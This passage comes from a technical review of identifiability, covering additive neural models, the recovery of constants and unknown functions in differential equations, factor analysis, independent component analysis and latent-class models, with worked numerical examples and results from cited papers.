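Park and colleagues' model, ANOVA-TPNN, satisfies the sum-to-zero condition throughout training. Its basic unit is a smooth step from 1 to a negative number c, with c set so that the step averages zero over the data. For example, if a quarter of the data lie beyond a sharp step, c is −3, because 0.75·1 + 0.25·(−3) = 0. A main effect is a weighted sum of these steps. An interaction multiplies steps for different inputs, so averaging over any one of those inputs still gives zero. Park and colleagues prove that enough of these units can approximate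 any component that satisfies the condition and has a limited slope.

They tested stability on nine data sets by drawing ten random training samples from each and comparing the ten versions of every component. Their score divides the squared deviations from the average curve by the total squared size of the curves, so identical curves score 0. These are three of the results:

| Data set | ANOVA-TPNN, main effects only | Neural additive model, main effects only | ANOVA-TPNN, with pairs | Neural additive model, with pairs |
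|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.012 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| Wine | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.087 |
| Abalone | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.047 |

ANOVA-TPNN was more stable than the neural additive model on all nine data sets, with and without interactions, and predicted about as well. Some of the difference may be harmless, since the score also worsens when a curve moves up or down without changing shape. But Park and colleagues report that ANOVA-TPNN's components became highly unstable when they removed the constraint, which is good evidence that the constraint contributes to the stability.

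They also tested whether the fitted models showed which components were really present. They generated data from three known functions, ranked each model's components by average size, and measured how often a component that belonged to the true function outranked one that did not. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| True function | Selection score, ANOVA-TPNN | Selection score, neural additive model | Prediction error, ANOVA-TPNN | Prediction error, neural additive model |
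|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.330 | 3.483 | 3.474 |
| 2 | 0.943 | 0.311 | 0.076 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.956 | 0.381 | 0.161 | 0.183 |

On the first function, the neural additive model predicted slightly better than ANOVA-TPNN but was worse than chance at identifying the real components. Constants and main effects can shift between unconstrained components, so a component's size is a bad measure of its importance. On the third function, a neural basis model, which shares its networks between curves, had the lowest prediction error of the three, at 0.137, but a selection score of only 0.477.

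The inputs in this experiment were independent, so it tests whether the constraint separates main effects from interactions, but it does not test concurvity. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that concurvity remains a problem. Park and colleagues trained ANOVA-TPNN to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female from attributes such as "no beard" and "wearing lipstick". In one fitted model, both attributes raised the predicted chance that the person was male. When they required the curves for these and several other attributes to slope in the expected direction, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.4%. Many of the attributes tend to occur together, so the other curves could probably compensate for one that sloped the wrong way. Park and colleagues used common sense about faces to choose the expected directions, which is not possible for most scientific questions.

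### What the Bayesian consistency theorem covers

With 50 inputs there are 19,600 possible three-way interactions, too many for each to have its own network. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the choice of components as another unknown. Its model, Bayesian-TPNN, starts from a prior that favours few components and uses random sampling to add, remove and alter them.

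Park and colleagues prove consistency both for the whole function and for each of its components. The result for components is the one that matters to someone reading the curves. For any component and any margin of error, however small, the posterior probability that the component differs from the true one by more than that margin goes to zero as the data grow. They measure the difference as a root mean square over the observed inputs.

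The proof for components relies on a simple inequality. Suppose the inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and their joint density is always between c and C. Then

error in any component ≤ √(C/c) · error in the whole function.

If the density ranges from 0.01 to 4, a component's error can be at most 20 times the error of the whole function. As the inputs get closer to duplicating each other, the minimum density c approaches zero and the bound becomes useless. The theorem therefore excludes perfect concurvity by assumption, with the same kind of density condition that Ferrere and colleagues use. It also assumes that the true components and their slopes are bounded.

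To simplify the proof of their theorem, Park and colleagues define the components by averaging over a uniform distribution, but the model they describe for practical use averages over the data. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent, that f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and that x₂ averages 0.1 in the data. The main effect of x₁ then has a slope of 1.5 in the theorem, but a slope of 1.1 in an accurate fit under the data distribution. Both describe the same function, but the published curve would not converge to the one in the theorem.

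The theorem's "true function" is also just the relationship between the inputs and the outcome in the population. That relationship can include the effect of an unrecorded cause, such as soil quality.

The theorem gives no sample size at which the components become reliable. In tests on three synthetic functions with 50 inputs, Bayesian-TPNN's selection scores for three-way interactions were 0.74, 0.97 and 0.66, so it was clearly better than chance on all three but far from perfect on two.

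### Penalising correlated curves

Siems and colleagues tackle concurvity directly. They train a neural additive model to minimise

prediction error + λ · (average absolute correlation between pairs of fitted curves),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their reasoning is that uncorrelated curves cannot cancel each other out. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated curves is the sum of their variances, so the total can be constant only if every curve is constant.

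This prevents cancellation within a single model, but two models can still differ. When the inputs are identical, a model that uses only x₁ and one that uses only x₂ both have a penalty of zero. Siems and colleagues ran simulations where the outcome equalled x₁. With identical inputs, the penalised models used one or the other depending on the random starting weights. When the correlation was 0.9, they used x₁ more often.

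An experiment on the California housing data compared 60 models trained with the penalty and 60 trained without it. Without the penalty, the curves for the number of households and the population were large and mostly cancelled each other out. With it, both were small. The penalty also made each input's importance vary less from one model to the next, but it raised the average test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. For some correlated pairs, such as latitude and longitude, the importance scores fell into two clusters, which suggests that different models still relied on different members of the pair.

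The penalty can also push a model away from the truth. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, where the inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The correct curves are x₁ and x₂ themselves, so their correlation is also 0.9 and their penalty is 0.9·λ. Among straight-line curves, the only way to reduce the penalty is to drop one input. The model 1.9·x₁ has a mean squared error of 0.19 and no penalty, so it beats the correct model when λ is above about 0.21 (0.19/0.9). The fitted curve for x₂ would then be flat, as if x₂ had no effect.

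Zhang and colleagues object that uncorrelated curves can still be strongly dependent, and one of Siems and colleagues' own experiments supports this. When X₁ = Z and X₂ = |Z|, the penalty reduced the correlation between the fitted curves from 0.92 to −0.03, but the value of the second curve was still approximately the absolute value of the first. Siems and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned how the inputs were related. It also means that the model had not separated the inputs' contributions, even though the penalty was close to zero.

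Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on the function

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1·x₁ − 0.1·x₂,

with normally distributed inputs that had a correlation of 0.9. As they increased λ, the curves became less correlated but remained dependent in a nonlinear way. They suggest a penalty based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect nonlinear dependence. That would answer the objection about dependence, but it would not help when the correct curves are themselves dependent, as they are for x₁ + x₂.

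Their example also has the ambiguity about interactions built into it. Zhang and colleagues describe the individual effects as sloping downwards, at −0.1 each. But min(x₁, x₂) equals (x₁ + x₂)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2, so the same function is

0.4·x₁ + 0.4·x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|/2,

with individual effects that slope upwards. Before asking whether a penalty recovers the right main effects, we need a rule that says which ones are right.

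### Do different fitting methods find the same curves?

Some evidence suggests that additive models are less arbitrary in practice than these examples imply. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, compared several ways of fitting one to the California housing data. Three quite different methods reached almost the same mean squared error on test data:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Train a neural additive model directly | 0.388 |
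| Fit each curve in turn to what the others leave unexplained, and repeat (backfitting) | 0.380 |
| Train an ordinary network with a penalty on interactions, then cut the connections between inputs | 0.395 |

The interaction penalty swaps the value of one input between two data points. If the model is additive, the sum of its two predictions stays the same. For the function x₁x₂, the predictions at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 1, but after the swap the points are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the predictions add up to 0.

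Fitting each curve separately to the outcome and then combining them was much worse, with an error of 0.499. The error comes from the same double counting as in the example with slopes of 1.9, and backfitting removes it over repeated rounds.

Di Cecco reports that the methods that converged also agreed on the curves. This agreement is most trustworthy where the data are dense, and Di Cecco advises caution about the parts of a curve more than two standard deviations from the input's average, where there are few data points.

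The agreement is expected because all of these methods search for the additive function with the lowest squared error. If the data cover the input space well, that function has only one set of curves, apart from constants. Agreement is therefore a good sign that training worked, and it makes it less likely that the curves are an arbitrary result of one algorithm. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, since all the methods would share any error caused by an unrecorded input or an interaction that no additive model can represent.

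The stability of the curves may also depend on which inputs the analyst includes. Siems and colleagues found unstable curves in data on the same Californian districts, but their inputs included totals, such as the number of bedrooms and the number of households, which both tend to rise with population. Di Cecco instead used averages, such as the average number of bedrooms and the average occupancy, which may be less correlated.

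## Can the constants and unknown functions in a differential equation be recovered?

A differential equation gives the rate at which a system changes, and scientists usually choose its terms with a mechanism in mind. Its constants might be the rates at which a drug moves between organs, or the rate at which infected people recover. But researchers can rarely measure every part of such a system, which often leaves some of the constants non-identifiable.

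Suppose x₁ is the amount of a drug in a patient's blood and x₂ the amount in the surrounding tissue, with

x₁′ = −a·x₁ + b·x₂
x₂′ = c·x₁ − d·x₂,

where a prime means a rate of change over time. The blood loses drug at rate a, and part of this, c, goes into the tissue. The tissue loses drug at rate d, and part of this, b, returns to the blood. The rest (a − c from the blood and d − b from the tissue) leaves the body. Blood tests measure x₁, but nobody measures x₂.

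### Eliminating the unmeasured variable

Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, use this pair of equations to illustrate differential algebra, a method that differentiates and combines equations until only measured variables remain. The first equation gives b·x₂ = x₁′ + a·x₁. Differentiating it and substituting the second equation for x₂′ gives

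x₁″ = −a·x₁′ + bc·x₁ − d·(b·x₂).

Replacing b·x₂ then gives the input-output equation

x₁″ + (a + d)·x₁′ + (ad − bc)·x₁ = 0.

With unlimited data from many starting points, x₁ and x₁′ take every combination of values, and only one pair of coefficients satisfies the equation for all of them. So a + d and ad − bc are identifiable. The four separate constants are not, as these two settings show:

| | a | b | c | d | a + d | ad − bc | Drug leaves the body from |
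|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | the blood only |
| Setting 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | the tissue only |

For the two settings to give the same blood curve, the unmeasured starting amount of drug in the tissue has to differ between them. If the blood starts with 1 unit of drug, then 3 units in the tissue under setting 1 and 2 units under setting 2 both give x₁′ = 0 at the start, and the blood curves are identical from then on. But if disease stopped the tissue from breaking down the drug, nothing would change under setting 1, while under setting 2 the drug would never leave the body.

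Knowing the starting value would help. If the drug starts entirely in the blood, its initial rate of change there is −a·x₁, which determines a. The sum a + d then gives d, and the other coefficient gives the product bc. But we still cannot determine b and c separately, because doubling one and halving the other doesn't change the drug level in the blood.

A single blood curve may also contain less information than the input-output equation implies. Under setting 1, if the tissue started with about 2.41 times as much drug as the blood, the blood level would fall as a single exponential at a rate of about 0.59, which gives only one equation for the two coefficients.

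### Profile likelihood

Differential algebra assumes perfect data. To see how well real measurements determine a constant, researchers often compute its profile likelihood. They fix the constant at one value, fit all the other parameters to the data, record the log-likelihood, and repeat for a range of values. Shifting each profile so that its maximum is zero makes the profiles easy to compare.

*Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models* (Simpson and Baker, 2024) demonstrates the method on an object cooling from 180 °C, with eleven noisy temperature readings over 100 minutes. The unknowns are the room temperature and a heat-transfer rate. The best-fit room temperature is 25.4 °C. If we fix it at 10 °C, the highest log-likelihood that any heat-transfer rate can achieve is −5.78.

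A 95% confidence interval contains every value whose profile is above −1.921, which is minus half the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For a bell-shaped likelihood, this gives the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the peak, because the log-likelihood at that distance is lower by 1.96²/2, or about 1.92. The interval for the room temperature runs from 17.0 to 33.0 °C, which includes the true value of 20 °C.

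A sharp peak like this one means that the data determine the constant fairly well. A broad plateau is a sign of practical non-identifiability, and a completely flat profile is a sign of structural non-identifiability. Simpson and Baker get flat profiles from a model of a morphogen, a chemical that spreads through an embryo from a source and decays as it goes. Once the concentration settles, it is

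U(x) = (J/√(kD)) · exp(−x·√(k/D))

at distance x, where J is the supply rate, D the rate of spreading and k the rate of decay. Doubling all three constants leaves the curve unchanged. When Simpson and Baker estimated J/√(kD) and √(k/D) instead, both had well-defined peaks. Researchers who need D itself could take measurements while the gradient is still forming, since doubling the constants makes it form twice as fast.

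### Fatality rates and delays in an epidemic

*Interpretability of Epidemiological Models* (Deva, Shingi and colleagues, 2021) studies a COVID-19 model used for forecasting in a large Indian city. In the model, people move from susceptible to exposed to infectious, and then either recover or die after a delay. Officials observe only the numbers of active, recovered and deceased cases.

Deva and colleagues add a third notion, statistical identifiability, between structural and practical identifiability. It depends on the observation period and the loss function (the measure of error that the fitting minimises), but not on the noise or the fitting method. A parameter is statistically identifiable if its loss profile is strictly convex, so that it has a single lowest point.

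They find the model structurally non-identifiable. One reason they give is that a high fatality rate with a long delay before death looks the same as a low fatality rate with a short delay. In their equations, if P is the fatality rate, T the average delay and r the growth rate of an epidemic in steady exponential growth, then

deaths per day = new cases per day · P/(1 + r·T).

If cases grow 10% per day, daily deaths equal 1% of daily new cases whether the fatality rate is 2% with a 10-day delay or 3% with a 20-day delay. A slightly shorter recovery time keeps the other counts the same too.

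Deva and colleagues state this trade-off as if it always held, but it is exact only during steady exponential growth. If new cases levelled off, daily deaths would climb to 2% of new cases in one version and 3% in the other. The ambiguity is therefore worst early in an epidemic, when governments most need the fatality rate.

They propose fixing the incubation period, the infectious period and the time to death, which doctors can estimate from individual patients. The remaining parameters then become structurally identifiable. In simulations, their profiles narrowed and long-range forecasts improved. However, Deva and colleagues fixed the three durations at their true values, which they knew because they had generated the data. If the true delay were 20 days and an analyst fixed it at 10, the fit to early data would be just as good, but the estimated fatality rate would be 2% instead of 3%.

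### When simplification gives a precise wrong answer

Fixing a formula carries the same risk as fixing a constant. Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, simulated cells multiplying in a dish according to

u′ = r·u·(1 − (u/K)^β),

where u is the cell density, K the highest density the dish can support and r the growth rate when cells are sparse. The data often cannot separate r from β, so researchers commonly set β to 1, which gives the standard logistic model. Browning and colleagues generated data with r = 1 and β = 2 and then fitted the standard model.

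The fits were excellent and r had a narrow confidence interval, but the estimate depended on how many cells were in the dish at the start. This is because the standard model matches the true growth only if r changes with density, from 1.1 at a tenth of the maximum density to 1.5 at half. A biologist comparing identical cells in two dishes with different starting densities would wrongly conclude that the cells were different.

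Browning and colleagues instead treat the effect of crowding as an unknown curve, with a Gaussian process prior (a probability distribution over smooth curves) centred on the logistic formula. This makes the estimates of r less precise but more accurate.

### Functions that absorb constants

Many researchers now use a neural network for the unknown function and keep the rest of the equation. They call the result a universal differential equation or, more loosely, a hybrid model. They aim to combine existing knowledge of the mechanism with what the network learns from data.

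Consider a protein that stimulates its own production. If X is its concentration, f(X) its unknown production rate and d its unknown decay rate, then

X′ = f(X) − d·X.

Choose any other decay rate d\* and let f\*(X) = f(X) + (d\* − d)·X. Then

f\*(X) − d\*·X = f(X) − d·X,

so the new pair gives exactly the same curve from every starting point. Loman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a single equation adds an unknown function of X to a known formula with unknown constants. Only the total rate of change is identifiable. The two versions would still disagree about an experiment that blocked production, since the protein would then decay at rate d in one and d\* in the other.

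This undermines a common reason for building hybrid models. A neural ordinary differential equation learns the entire rate of change and assumes nothing about the mechanism. Loman and colleagues prove that its functions are identifiable exactly when every variable is observed. In several of their hybrid models, the total rates of change are also the only identifiable quantities, so specifying some terms in advance doesn't help recover the mechanism. For example, a model of microbes might subtract d·X + c·X² from an unknown growth function. A biologist could report the fitted values of d and c, but any other values would have fitted equally well.

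Some knowledge about an unknown function can help identify a model's constants. In a predator-prey model, for example, the unknown interaction function must be zero when either species is absent. The prey's own growth rate applies even without predators, so the interaction function cannot compensate for a change in it. If both species are observed, all the constants and functions in this model are identifiable.

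### Which restrictions on the function are enough?

Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, examine what restrictions on f would do for the protein model. Differentiating the formula for f\* gives its slope:

slope of f\* = slope of f + (d\* − d).

Suppose biologists know that production levels off at high concentrations, so the slopes of f and f\* must both approach zero as X grows. Then d\* must equal d, and the function and the constant are both identifiable. If they know only that production never decreases with X, the slope of f\* cannot be negative. Where f has levelled off, this requires d\* ≥ d, which rules out decay rates that are too low but allows any that are too high.

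Both conclusions concern arbitrarily large concentrations, but data cover a limited range. In Loman and Baker's simulation, d = 0.5 and the protein's concentration rises from 0.18 to about 1.2. A function that compensated for an extra decay rate of 0.5 within this range and levelled off beyond it would satisfy the first restriction and fit the data perfectly. Researchers therefore need observations from the region where production has levelled off, or a good reason to think they have them.

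In the simulation, Loman and Baker compared three models that assumed different amounts of prior knowledge about the production function. The first used the exact function, so only the decay rate d was unknown. The second used the right formula, a Hill function (an S-shaped curve common in biology), but its three constants were unknown. The third used a small neural network in place of the formula. All three fitted the data equally well. The first two determined d well, but the network model could fit the data with a wide range of decay rates.

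### Refitting the function many times

A profile likelihood works for a constant but not for a whole function, so Loman and Baker fit the same model repeatedly from different random starting weights and compare the resulting curves. They usually continue until they have 100 to 200 good fits, keeping a fit only if its likelihood is at least as high as that of the true parameters. This excludes runs in which the optimisation failed.

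With real data nobody knows the true parameters, so Loman and Baker also tried keeping every fit within 1.92 of the best log-likelihood, with similar results. If the curves from these fits differ widely, the data do not determine the function, but even if they agree, the function may still be non-identifiable because the network or the optimiser may be unable to reach the alternatives.

Their main test of this method adds a second protein Y to the loop:

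X′ = f(Y) − d·X
Y′ = X − d·Y.

This model is structurally identifiable even if only X is measured. The table shows the average distance between the fitted versions of f, from 20 measurement times:

| Measurements | Right formula, unknown constants | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| X only, 10% noise | 1.01 | 8.70 |
| X and Y, 10% noise | 0.0006 | 0.13 |
| X and Y, 30% noise | 0.0006 | 0.16 |

With measurements of X alone, every model matched the data, but both models that had to learn f predicted the wrong course for Y. Different fits also gave very different predictions for Y, so a researcher without access to the true curve could have seen from the ensemble that these predictions were unreliable. But with 80 measurements and only 1% noise, X alone was enough to recover f and d.

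The choice of what to measure can also decide whether a model is structurally identifiable. Loman and colleagues analyse the same loop with different decay rates, c for X and d for Y. If only Y is measured, the input-output equation is

Y″ = −(c + d)·Y′ + f(Y) − cd·Y.

The rates (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.5) have the same sum, and adding 0.06·Y to f makes up for the difference in their products. But if only X is measured, both rates and f are identifiable, even though f is a function of Y, provided f is locally invertible and not a straight line, and d is not zero. Loman and colleagues confirmed this pattern by plotting the 25 best fits for each kind of measurement. The fits all followed the true function when X was measured, but spread out around it when Y was measured.

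### An insect population

In the two-protein model, better data improved the estimate of d, the recovery of f and the prediction of the unmeasured protein together. Loman and Baker's model of an insect population, which follows eggs, larvae and adults, behaves differently. Larvae die at a rate that depends on how crowded they are. The researchers used measurements of larvae and adults to try to recover the egg-laying rate and the mortality function, and to predict the number of eggs. They took the four other rates as known because the full model is structurally non-identifiable.

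They simulated ten levels of data quality, from 30 measurements with 7% noise to 100 measurements with 1% noise, with 40 data sets at each level. Replacing the mortality formula with a network made the mortality function, the egg predictions, and the estimated egg-laying rate much less accurate. As the data improved, the network version's estimate of the egg-laying rate improved more slowly than the other two results, so the accuracy of one result was a poor guide to the accuracy of the others.

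The difficulty probably arises partly because more eggs and higher larval mortality can produce the same number of larvae as fewer eggs and lower mortality. Counts of larvae and adults can distinguish these cases only if the population's size changes over time.

### When a network costs little

Loman and Baker nevertheless conclude that replacing a formula with a network often reduces identifiability surprisingly little. In the two-protein model, the profiles for d were almost as narrow with the network as with the right formula. When both proteins were measured, the fitted functions varied over 200 times more with the network but stayed close to the truth. The result held for several simulated data sets and for a different model. The formula had a clear advantage in one other setting, where the data covered only the lower part of the S-shaped curve and the formula supplied information about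 the rest.

The case for a neural network is stronger when the formula might be wrong. Loman and Baker simulated an epidemic in which the infection rate did not rise in proportion to the number of infected people, and measured only that number. The standard model, which assumes proportionality, fitted well, but its narrow profile for the recovery rate was centred on the wrong value. The model also predicted too large an outbreak. The network's profile was consistent with the true recovery rate and barely wider than that of the correct formula. The error from the standard model was fairly small in this example.

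General knowledge about a function's shape can be worth as much as a formula. In a chain of four proteins where each represses the next, the researchers measured only the last one. The average distances between fitted functions were:

| What the model assumes about the function | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Right formula, unknown constants | 10.4 |
| Network, decreasing and within known bounds | 0.74 |
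| Network, decreasing | 7.4 |
| Network, only required to be non-negative | 3.7 × 10¹³ |

The bounded network did better than the formula partly because Loman and Baker gave the exact true bounds only to the network. A biologist would rarely know the bounds so precisely.

A third experiment had two unknown functions. Loman and Baker report that replacing one with a network had little effect on recovering the other, but their measurements are less favourable. Replacing only the activation function raised the average distance between fitted repression functions from 0.002 to 1.07, even though the repression function still had the right formula. The fits still approximately recovered the true function, and the profile for the decay rate hardly changed.

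### Unknown measuring instruments

Sometimes the equations are known but the relationship between the system and the measurements is not. For instance, the amount of virus in wastewater rises with the number of infected people, but the exact relationship is unknown. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, ask when such a relationship, Y = h(X), can be learned along with the constants in the equations. They assume that h is smooth and either always rises or always falls.

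A substance that only decays is the worst case. Readings of e^(−t) could come from an instrument that reports X itself while X falls as e^(−t), or from one that reports the square root of X while X falls as e^(−2t). Neither the decay rate nor h, the function that converts X to a reading, is therefore identifiable.

Adding production at a known constant rate makes both of them identifiable. X then settles at a steady level, and near that level any smooth h with a non-zero slope is nearly a straight line. The readings therefore approach their final value at the same exponential rate as X, which gives the decay rate. An unknown instrument generally distorts the size of the readings but not their timing, so constants that control timing are easier to recover.

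For an epidemic observed only through wastewater, this means the recovery rate is identifiable. The transmission rate and h are identifiable only up to a scale factor, because the same readings could come from a small population or a large one. Once the total population is known, everything is identifiable. This is a structural result, and Loman and colleagues leave open how much noise it can tolerate.

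### Choosing a network by its identifiability

*Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) proposes choosing the size of a neural network partly by how well the data determine its weights, whereas researchers usually choose it by how well the network predicts. The proposed method, iNODE, is restricted to networks with at least four observations per parameter. It expresses each network as an explicit formula inside the differential equation and fits all the parameters together. The Fisher information matrix then gives a confidence interval for every weight and mechanistic constant.

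The method ranks the candidates on four measures (prediction error, the Akaike information criterion, and the largest and the median confidence interval) and picks the one with the lowest total rank. An optional last step removes weights that are both small and poorly determined, and refits the rest. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto compared iNODE with conventional training on four simulated systems:

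| System | Parameters, iNODE | Parameters, conventional | Error compared | iNODE | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, fully learned | 32 | 1,362 | Prediction from a new start | about 4% | 12–14% |
| Oscillator, one equation known | 33 | 881 | Prediction from a new start | under 1.5% | 24–26% |
| Two interacting species | 14 | 630 | Two changing interaction rates | 3.8%, 2.0% | 5.5%, 2.3% |
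| Epidemic | 8 | 34 | Changing transmission rate | 0.16% | 20.35% |

The conventional model predicted the course of the epidemic to within about 1%, even though its transmission rate was badly wrong.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of selecting for identifiability. iNODE used a global search to fit its parameters, while the conventional models used gradient descent from a local starting point. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto acknowledge that network size alone cannot explain the gap. The conventional search for the epidemic model also included the network that iNODE selected, but did not recover the transmission rate as well as iNODE did.

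Loman and Baker argue that testing whether a network's weights are identifiable is uninformative, since different weights can represent the same function. The duplicated hidden unit described earlier, for example, makes the Fisher information matrix singular without making the function any less certain. Poorly determined weights are therefore a reason to try a smaller network, but they do not prove that the learned function is arbitrary. A small network can also be too simple to represent the true function, and its narrow confidence intervals would then be as misleading as those of the standard logistic model.

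The most widely useful result may be that observing a system from different starting conditions can narrow parameter estimates far more than observing it for longer. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto showed this in an eight-parameter epidemic model by changing only the observations. With 60 measurements of one outbreak, the widest confidence interval extended 1,757% either side of its estimate. Following the outbreak for longer, with 80 measurements, reduced this to 474%, while taking 40 measurements from each of two outbreaks with different starting conditions reduced it to 17%. Loman and Baker found a similar benefit in their model with two unknown functions. Measuring one of its three proteins from a single starting point gave wrong predictions for the other two, but measuring the same protein from four starting points was enough to predict all three.

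## When can hidden variables be recovered from observed ones?

In the differential equation models, the unmeasured variables were defined in advance, such as the amount of drug in a patient's tissue. Someone who explains test scores by verbal ability, or cell measurements by the activity of groups of genes, must infer both the hidden variables and their effects on the data. This gives the model extra freedom, because a change in the effects can cancel a change in the variables.

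### Rotating the factors

Factor analysis, like the probabilistic principal component analysis described earlier, explains many measurements x by a few hidden factors z:

x = Bz + noise.

The entries of B, called loadings, are the factors' effects on the measurements. In the standard model the factors are independent N(0, 1) variables, and the noise is normal and independent across measurements. The covariance matrix of the data is then BB′ + Σ, where Σ contains the noise variances. Let P be a rotation matrix, so that PP′ is the identity matrix. Replacing B with BP gives

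(BP)(BP)′ + Σ = B(PP′)B′ + Σ = BB′ + Σ.

The matching factors, P′z, are again independent N(0, 1) variables, so both versions imply the same distribution of the data.

Suppose two vocabulary tests depend on one factor and two arithmetic tests depend on another. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives a second set of loadings:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
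| Each vocabulary test | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Each arithmetic test | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In both versions, the two vocabulary tests have a covariance of 1, and a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test have a covariance of 0. One psychologist could report separate verbal and numerical abilities, while another could report a general ability plus a leaning towards numbers over words. They would disagree about what happens to the scores if a lesson changes just one factor.

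*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) reviews assumptions that rule out rotation. One makes the loadings triangular, so that only the first factor affects the first measurement, only the first two affect the second, and so on. This gives a special role to whichever measurements happen to come first. Another requires each factor to have at least two anchor features, which are measurements that depend on no other factor. In the table, only the unrotated loadings meet this condition. But if the true factors were a general ability and a leaning, an analyst who assumed anchor features would get the wrong factors from any amount of data.

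### Independent sources that are not normal

Independent component analysis (ICA) makes assumptions about the factors instead of the loadings. It models the data as x = Az, where the hidden factors in z are independent and not normally distributed.

Suppose two independent sources, z₁ and z₂, each equal −1 or 1 with equal probability. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. These are uncorrelated, but exactly one of them is zero in every observation, so they are not independent. An analyst who assumes the sources are independent can therefore reject the rotated pair. If the sources were normally distributed with equal variances, the rotated pair would also be independent, and the analyst could not reject it.

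The general result rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem: if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums is normal. If another set of independent sources also fits the data, each of them is a weighted sum of the true sources, so a non-normal true source can appear in only one of them. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) gives the classical conclusion that A is identifiable up to the order and scale of its columns exactly when at most one source is normal. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) adds a third harmless ambiguity for models with a constant term, since shifting a source and adjusting the constant leaves the observed variables unchanged. Sources that are only slightly non-normal are still structurally identifiable, but telling the right rotation from the others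 takes a lot of data.

The same theorem can apply to concepts inside a neural network. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) assumes that a network's internal activations are an invertible linear mixture of independent concepts, at most one of which is normally distributed. Any linear transformation that makes the components independent then recovers the concepts, up to order and scale. Independence is a demanding assumption. In the celebrity photographs described earlier, wearing lipstick and having no beard tend to occur together, so a method that looks for independent components could not recover those two concepts.

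When there are more sources than measurements, the mixing matrix A is still identifiable if no source is normally distributed and no two columns of A are proportional. But knowing A is no longer enough to recover the value of each source in each observation. For example, two measurements cannot determine three unknown source values without a further assumption, such as the sparsity that sparse autoencoders rely on.

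### Hidden classes

A hidden variable can also be a category, such as whether a patient has a disease that no test detects with certainty. A latent-class model assumes that test results are independent among patients in the same class. With two classes and two yes-or-no tests, it has five parameters: the share of patients with the disease and each test's chance of a positive result in each class. The data supply only three free probabilities, because the probabilities of the four possible pairs of results add up to 1.

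In all three of these settings, both tests are positive in 34% of patients, both are negative in 34%, and each test is the only positive one in 16%:

| Setting | Patients who are ill | Test 1 positive (ill / healthy) | Test 2 positive (ill / healthy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |
| B | 50% | 95% / 5% | 70% / 30% |
| C | 36% | 90% / 27.5% | 90% / 27.5% |

A third test adds two parameters and four free probabilities, bringing both totals to seven. Suppose setting A is true and the third test is as accurate as the other two. The covariance between two tests is s·(1 − s)·D₁·D₂, where s is the share of patients who are ill and D is the difference between a test's positive rates in ill and healthy patients. Setting B is ruled out because the third test would need a D of 0.4 to match its covariance with the first test and 0.9 to match its covariance with the second. Setting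 C can match all three covariances, but it is ruled out because it implies that all three tests are positive in 27.6% of patients, and the true figure is 26%.

A theorem by Joseph Kruskal gives a general condition. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, apply it to three observed variables and r classes. For each observed variable, write down a matrix with one row per class, containing the probability of each result in that class. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If every class has positive probability and

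I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

the parameters are identifiable up to the numbering of the classes. In setting A each test has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which are linearly independent, so each Kruskal rank is 2. The sum is 6, which is exactly what the condition requires for two classes. A test that came out positive equally often in both classes would have two identical rows and a Kruskal rank of 1, and the condition would fail.

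The remaining symmetry is label swapping. Exchanging the names "ill" and "healthy", along with all their probabilities, leaves the distribution unchanged. A doctor can tell which class is which by assuming that ill patients test positive more often. Allman and colleagues warn that label swapping can cause serious problems in Bayesian analysis, where averaging over both labellings makes the classes look identical.

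A model can have fewer parameters than there are free probabilities and still not be identifiable. Allman and colleagues cite Leo Goodman's analysis of a model with three classes and four yes-or-no tests, which has 14 parameters and 15 free probabilities. Its parameters are not identifiable because the model can produce only a 13-dimensional set of distributions. Adding a fifth test makes them identifiable for almost all parameter values. Allman and colleagues prove this by combining the five tests into groups of two, two and one, then applying Kruskal's condition to the groups. They show in the same way that 2·⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no tests are enough for r classes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so seven tests are enough for eight classes.

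Repeated observations can replace different tests. In a hidden Markov model, the hidden class changes over time and depends only on the class before it. Given the present class, the past, present and future observations are independent, so they can serve as the three groups. With two hidden classes and yes-or-no observations, the distribution of three consecutive observations generally identifies all the parameters.

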